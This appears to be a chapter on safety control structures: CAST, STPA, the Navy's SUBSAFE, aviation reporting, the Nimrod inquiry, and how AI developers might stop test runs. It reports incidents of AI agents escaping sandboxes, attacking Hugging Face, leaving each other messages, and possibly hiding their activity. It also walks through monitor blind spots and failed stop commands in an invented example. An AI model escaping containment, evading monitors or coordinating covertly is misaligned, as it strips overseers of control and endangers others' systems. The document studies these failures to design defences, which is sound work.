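The incidents so far do not settle the matter. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's break-ins also began in environments that were supposed to be sealed. Together with the British institute's runs, this makes it hard to blame OpenAI's managers alone. But those environments were evidently not sealed, so the incidents do not show how the models would have fared against a good sandbox. If California's account of the escape on 20 September is accurate, an agent got past OpenAI's strengthened controls, as Mowshowitz would expect. The two-hour delay in stopping it is the kind of fault Khlaaf has in mind.

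Mowshowitz's prediction is the hardest to test, because he expects the controls to fail eventually and gives no date. A year without reported incidents would not refute him, since that would also happen if models had learned to hide what they were doing. Cotra gave a date, around February 2027, but she predicted what agents would be able to do, so checking her prediction would require testing them. Khlaaf's is easier to check if companies publish the number of attempted escapes as well as successful ones. If attempts rose while successful escapes fell, that would mean better sandboxes were stopping models that still tried to escape.

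## How to examine and repair a safety control structure

Two procedures based on Nancy Leveson's accident model are used to find the weak points in a control structure. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is used after an accident, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is used to look for ways one could happen. Both examine which people or devices are supposed to keep the system within its limits, what information they have about it, and what they can do. Both produce a list of changes. The US Navy and American aviation made changes of this kind decades ago, so there is a long record to judge them by.

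### CAST on a model that chose patients

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, work through a case from a public database of AI incidents. A health system used a machine learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Black patients in the programme turned out to be much sicker than white patients with the same score. The model had probably passed over other Black patients who needed the care. CAST has five steps:

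1. Assemble the basic information: the loss, the hazard, the safety constraint and the events leading up to the loss.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Examine each controller's responsibilities, its part in the loss and its reasons for acting as it did.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination.
5. Create a programme of improvements.

The first step revealed the model's main fault: its score measured the wrong thing, as the injury rate did at Texas City. The developers had trained the model on old insurance claims to predict each patient's cost, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. The hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to a doctor. But some groups get less medical care than they need, so their past claims were low and the model gave them low scores.

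The third step also covers the administrators, who approved a model whose workings they could not see, and the doctors, who could have enrolled patients the model had missed. An ordinary investigation might have stopped at telling the engineers to choose a better measure. According to Walsh and Schulker, the doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias themselves. The obvious repair, giving doctors the final decision, might therefore have changed little. The fourth step showed that none of these people learned the results of the model's choices. The recommendations include predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, and publishing anonymous results so that outsiders can see a disparity between groups.

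The analysis started from a database entry, so the reasons it gives for what the engineers and administrators did are probably inferences. An investigator with access to the hospital would interview them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the comfort of finding and fixing one cause while the process that produced it continues. *Investigation of the Use of CAST* (2021) describes a small trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in which staff learned the method without much difficulty but wanted a larger exercise on realistic events before relying on it.

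### The four steps of STPA

STPA examines a control structure before anything has gone wrong, ideally while the design is still cheap to change. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out four steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. Model the control structure.
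3. Identify the unsafe control actions, meaning those that would lead to a hazard in some particular situation.
4. Work out why a controller might take such an action, and why a safe action might have no effect.

The third step uses the four types of mistake that the tank operator could make. A controller may fail to take a needed action, take one that causes a hazard, take the right one too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

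Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete. They also say STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison. Both developed or teach the method, and Leveson conceded in 2026 that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method.

The comparison she considers best involved a fertilizer plant. A HAZOP team had analysed part of the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, and none of the 436 covered a valve closure that would have helped prevent it. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing of the fire, then analysed the same design in less than half the time and found the problem.

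This is encouraging, but HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA in this comparison because the plant had already had an incident that HAZOP had missed. A fairer trial would apply both methods to many plants before anyone knew which would have accidents.

### An STPA example at an invented AI developer

Suppose an AI developer tests its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, where a model may use only the machines on a fixed list. The developer wants to enforce the constraint that a test run must stop when a model leaves that environment.

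The losses the company wants to prevent are damage to other people's computers and loss of control over its own. The hazard is that a model under test is active outside its permitted environment. Describing the hazard as "the firewall fails" would be a mistake, because a failed firewall is only one possible cause and the analysts might overlook the others. STPA allows constraints that prevent a hazard and constraints that limit the harm once it has occurred. The company's constraint is of the second kind, so it needs a time limit. In trials, the fastest model took 60 minutes after getting out to do any damage, so the company requires the run to stop within that time.

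The company's next step is to list the controllers.

| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | Page the on-call engineer | Network traffic and the model's written reasoning |
| On-call engineer | Stop or pause a run | Alerts from the monitor, and the run's logs |
| Test manager | Start and restart runs | Test scores, and the engineer's notes |
| Head of research | Set deadlines and decide who may stop a run | A weekly progress report |

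The table already exposes a weakness. The head of research has the most power over the tests but hears only about progress.

The analysts then go through the four types of unsafe control action. Each entry must name the controller, the action and the situation that makes the action unsafe.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The engineer does not stop the run when the model is active outside |
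| Taken, and causes a hazard | The test manager restarts the run while the way out is still open |
| Taken, but too weak | The engineer stops one run when models in other runs are using the same way out |
| Wrong time | The engineer stops the run more than 60 minutes after the model gets out |
| Wrong duration | The engineer lifts a pause while programs the model started are still running outside |

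The third row is a variety of the second type. The situations describe the real state of the system. The manager may restart the run because he wrongly believes that someone has closed the way out, but that belief belongs in the fourth step, which covers causes.

| Likely cause | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| The engineer thinks the outside activity is part of the test | Every alert must show which machines are permitted, and contact with any other machine counts as an escape |
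| She is not sure she may stop another team's run | The company must give her written authority to stop any run without asking |
| She is asleep or busy with another alert | The run must stop automatically if nobody answers within 15 minutes |
| The monitor cannot see traffic that passes through a shared service | Staff must regularly send harmless traffic through every shared service to check that the monitor reports it |
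| The stop command ends the model's main program but not the others it started | The command must cut off the whole environment, through a channel the model cannot reach |
| The test manager is behind schedule | Someone outside his team must see evidence that the way out is closed before approving a restart |
| The weekly report has no place for escapes | The head of research must receive a separate report of each one |

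The company can check whether it meets the time limit by adding up the delays. If the monitor reviews activity every five minutes, a page takes two minutes, the engineer has 30 minutes to decide and a shutdown takes ten, the longest total delay is 47 minutes. If she does not answer and a second engineer is paged after 15 minutes, the total rises to 62 minutes, which is too long. If an automatic shutdown starts instead after 15 minutes without an answer, the total is 32 minutes.

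This example benefits from hindsight, because the events at OpenAI in July 2026 suggested several of the causes. A team doing the analysis in 2025 might not have imagined agents leaving messages for one another in a software store. It could still have concluded that every shared service must be tested, and those tests would have covered the store.

### SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's best guess is that a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then blocked the air pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

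Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During her last stay in the shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on the understanding that the inspections would not delay the ship. Thresher went to sea even though 14 per cent of the inspected joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. The programme is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

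SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. A technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow an exception. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, must build the submarine to those standards, and cannot grant himself an exception even if he is behind schedule. A safety and quality office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence for its safety with representatives of the other two offices present, and any of the three can halt certification until they have resolved a problem. At NASA, by contrast, Lawrence Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint on the booster seals and waived it.

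The programme also requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed records of each weld, inspection and pressure test. Work without a record cannot be certified, however well it was done, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to dive. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repairs must document that work too. With a similar rule, the missing bolts in the Alaska Airlines door plug might have been caught, since the lack of a record would have been enough to hold the aircraft back.

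Audits check both the submarines and the organisations that work on them, including the Navy's own headquarters. In the mid-1980s, according to Sullivan, they found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to see standards as goals instead of firm requirements. NASA had drifted in the same way, but the submarine programme's own auditors and a group of senior engineers found the problem before a submarine sank. The Navy now requires staff to attend yearly training, where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

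### What the submarine record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had no SUBSAFE certificate. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, says the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

Chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall. At one loss every three years, the Navy would have expected about 13 more in the 40 years to 2003, and the probability of one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000. This comparison exaggerates the improvement under SUBSAFE, because the loss rate had already fallen. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines outside combat (Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher), or about one every six years. At that rate, the probability of one or none in 40 years is still only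 about 1 per cent.

Even so, SUBSAFE may not have caused the whole improvement. In the same years, the Navy was replacing its older diesel submarines with nuclear ones and changing its designs, training and operating rules. It applied SUBSAFE to its whole fleet, so there is no similar group of submarines without the programme for comparison.

The loss of Scorpion does not settle the question either. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but NAVSEA says the submarine sank for unknown reasons. If NAVSEA is right, nobody can say whether certification would have saved it.

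A fraud case also weakens the argument that the Navy's paperwork keeps its submarines safe. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, produced steel castings for submarine hulls for 30 years, and many of them had failed laboratory tests. Its director of metallurgy falsified the results for more than 240 batches. The Navy did not lose a submarine even though some of the records it required were false. Wide safety margins in the design may explain some of the safety that the Navy credits to its paperwork.

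The best evidence for SUBSAFE is probably its mechanism. It gives the power to stop work to people who are not responsible for the schedule, and the audits of the 1980s show that the programme could detect its own decline. Its safety record is consistent with a programme that works, but another industry could not tell from the record alone which part to copy.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

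While SUBSAFE relies on inspectors and records, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, relies on people admitting their mistakes. It grew out of the crash of TWA flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

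The FAA began a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA has no such power, so the FAA asked it to run the programme, which depends on three protections.

A pilot, controller or mechanic can report to NASA in confidence, with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts may phone them for more detail. They then return the strip, stamped as proof of the report, and keep no record of the name. This protection does not cover reports of accidents or crimes.

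**Limited immunity.** If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence. This applies only if he reported the mistake within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and he had not committed another in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or a pilot who is not competent to fly.

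An independent host receives the reports, so the people who read them cannot punish the people who write them. Federal rules also generally bar the FAA from using the reports as evidence against a pilot.

The reporting system gives the control loop feedback that people would otherwise be too afraid to provide. It can't change a route or ground an aircraft. NASA sends alerts to the FAA and others, who decide what to do. For example, airline pilots voluntarily reported close calls near Reagan National, but their reports did not get Route 4 moved.

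NASA has received about two million reports, but they don't account for all of the large improvement in American airline safety since 1976. The same crash in 1974 led the FAA to require airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and collision-avoidance equipment, better radar and better training came later. As in hospitals, the number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, and a pilot who thinks a controller saw his mistake has an extra reason to file one. A report can reveal a particular hazard, as the United crew's would have done, but nobody can tell from the total how many accidents the system has prevented.

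### OpenAI's pause rule and outside evaluators

AI developers have begun to adopt similar repairs. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a rule for serious alerts from its new monitoring system. If the staff paged about an alert cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue without having to show that it was safe. The new rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue.

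The rule looks fast enough. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so a pause should come within about an hour. The agents in July took about three days to reach Hugging Face's data. But if California's account of the September escape is right, that run continued for two hours after the alert, so either the alert did not trigger the rule or people did not follow it in time.

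In August OpenAI was still working on software to stop a run when nobody answers a page, a way to halt every test of a given type at once, and rules about who may approve a restart. These would deal with three of the faults in the invented example: the engineer who does not answer, the stop that is too narrow and the restart that comes too soon.

Only OpenAI can enforce the pause rule directly, but California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, offers an indirect way to enforce it. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation. If OpenAI wrote the pause rule into its framework, the state's attorney general could penalise it for breaking the rule.

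Embedded outside evaluators would work inside the company and see its tests as they happen. METR and Redwood Research arrived after the July incident and saw what OpenAI chose to show them. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. In October OpenAI said its contracts with outside assessors were nearly complete. Such evaluators repair the observation part of the control loop, but their access depends on a contract that the developer can decline to renew. They would have more influence if the contract also let them report directly to the board or a regulator, and required a written answer.

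### Reporting duties, whistleblowers and audits

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow: a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue in good faith that the July attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, met neither test. Aviation's reporting system collects near-misses because they are more common than disasters, but a definition based on injuries excludes most of them.

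The law also forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel. The ban on retaliation covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR is not on that list, so an employee who tells an outside evaluator about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Employees can sue if the company retaliates, although David Lochridge's experience at OceanGate suggests that this right may come too late to help.

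The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. On 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the Commission was due to gain the power to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. However, the Act mainly concerns models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. EU whistleblower rules, enforced by national courts and authorities, protect people who report breaches of the Act.

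Illinois's audit law addresses the developer's control over the evidence about itself. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that how much any such law helps will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also calls for an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

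| Measure | Part of the loop it repairs | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause rule | Authority to stop, and the burden of proof | OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent observation | The parties to the contract |
| California's incident reports | Feedback to the state | The state's attorney general |
| California's whistleblower rules | Feedback that fear would filter out | Employees, through the courts |
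| EU incident reports | Feedback to the regulator | The European Commission |
| EU whistleblower rules | Feedback that fear would filter out | National courts and authorities |
| Illinois's audit law | Independent checks on the developer | The state |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside checks | Nobody |

Most of these measures give people better information, but none lets an outsider stop a test run while it is going wrong, as any of SUBSAFE's three offices can stop a certification. NASA lets pilots report their own mistakes without giving the regulator or their employer a reason to punish them, and none of these measures does the same for engineers at AI companies.

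### How procedure becomes paperwork

Experienced engineers often object that measures like these produce documents instead of safety. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports their objection. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire near Kandahar, Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger came from the aircraft's design and had existed for decades.

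BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the aircraft less than two years before the fire. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger, but this one was full of errors. BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and neither the defence ministry's project team nor its independent adviser had made the company finish the work. Because the Nimrod had flown successfully for some 30 years, most of the people involved assumed it was safe.

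Leveson points to the inquiry's finding that the safety work set out to show that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for features that might be unsafe. She thinks this is typical of safety work done late, when a serious flaw would be very expensive to correct and everyone hopes not to find one.

A safety case written that way can be worse than none, because it gives managers a reason to stop looking for problems. An STPA analysis or the 30-minute rule could have the same effect. A tired engineer who gets ten alerts a night could learn to type "false alarm" just before each 30-minute deadline, and the company's records would still show perfect compliance.

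This doesn't mean companies should have fewer procedures. Boeing's workers skipped a record and then left the bolts out of the door plug, and Walkerton suffered because the province had no reporting rule for private laboratories. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for risks. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who work with the system.

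One useful way to test any procedure is to check whether it can produce an unwelcome answer and whether anything changes when it does. The AI developer in the invented example could send a harmless imitation of an escaping model through its network at random times, without warning the staff, and measure how long it takes to stop the run. Twenty successful drills in a row would make it unlikely that the stop fails more than about 14 per cent of the time, because a stop with that failure rate would pass all twenty only about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰). A 14 per cent failure rate is still high for a safeguard, so the company would need many more drills, or a second safeguard, before it could rely on the stop.
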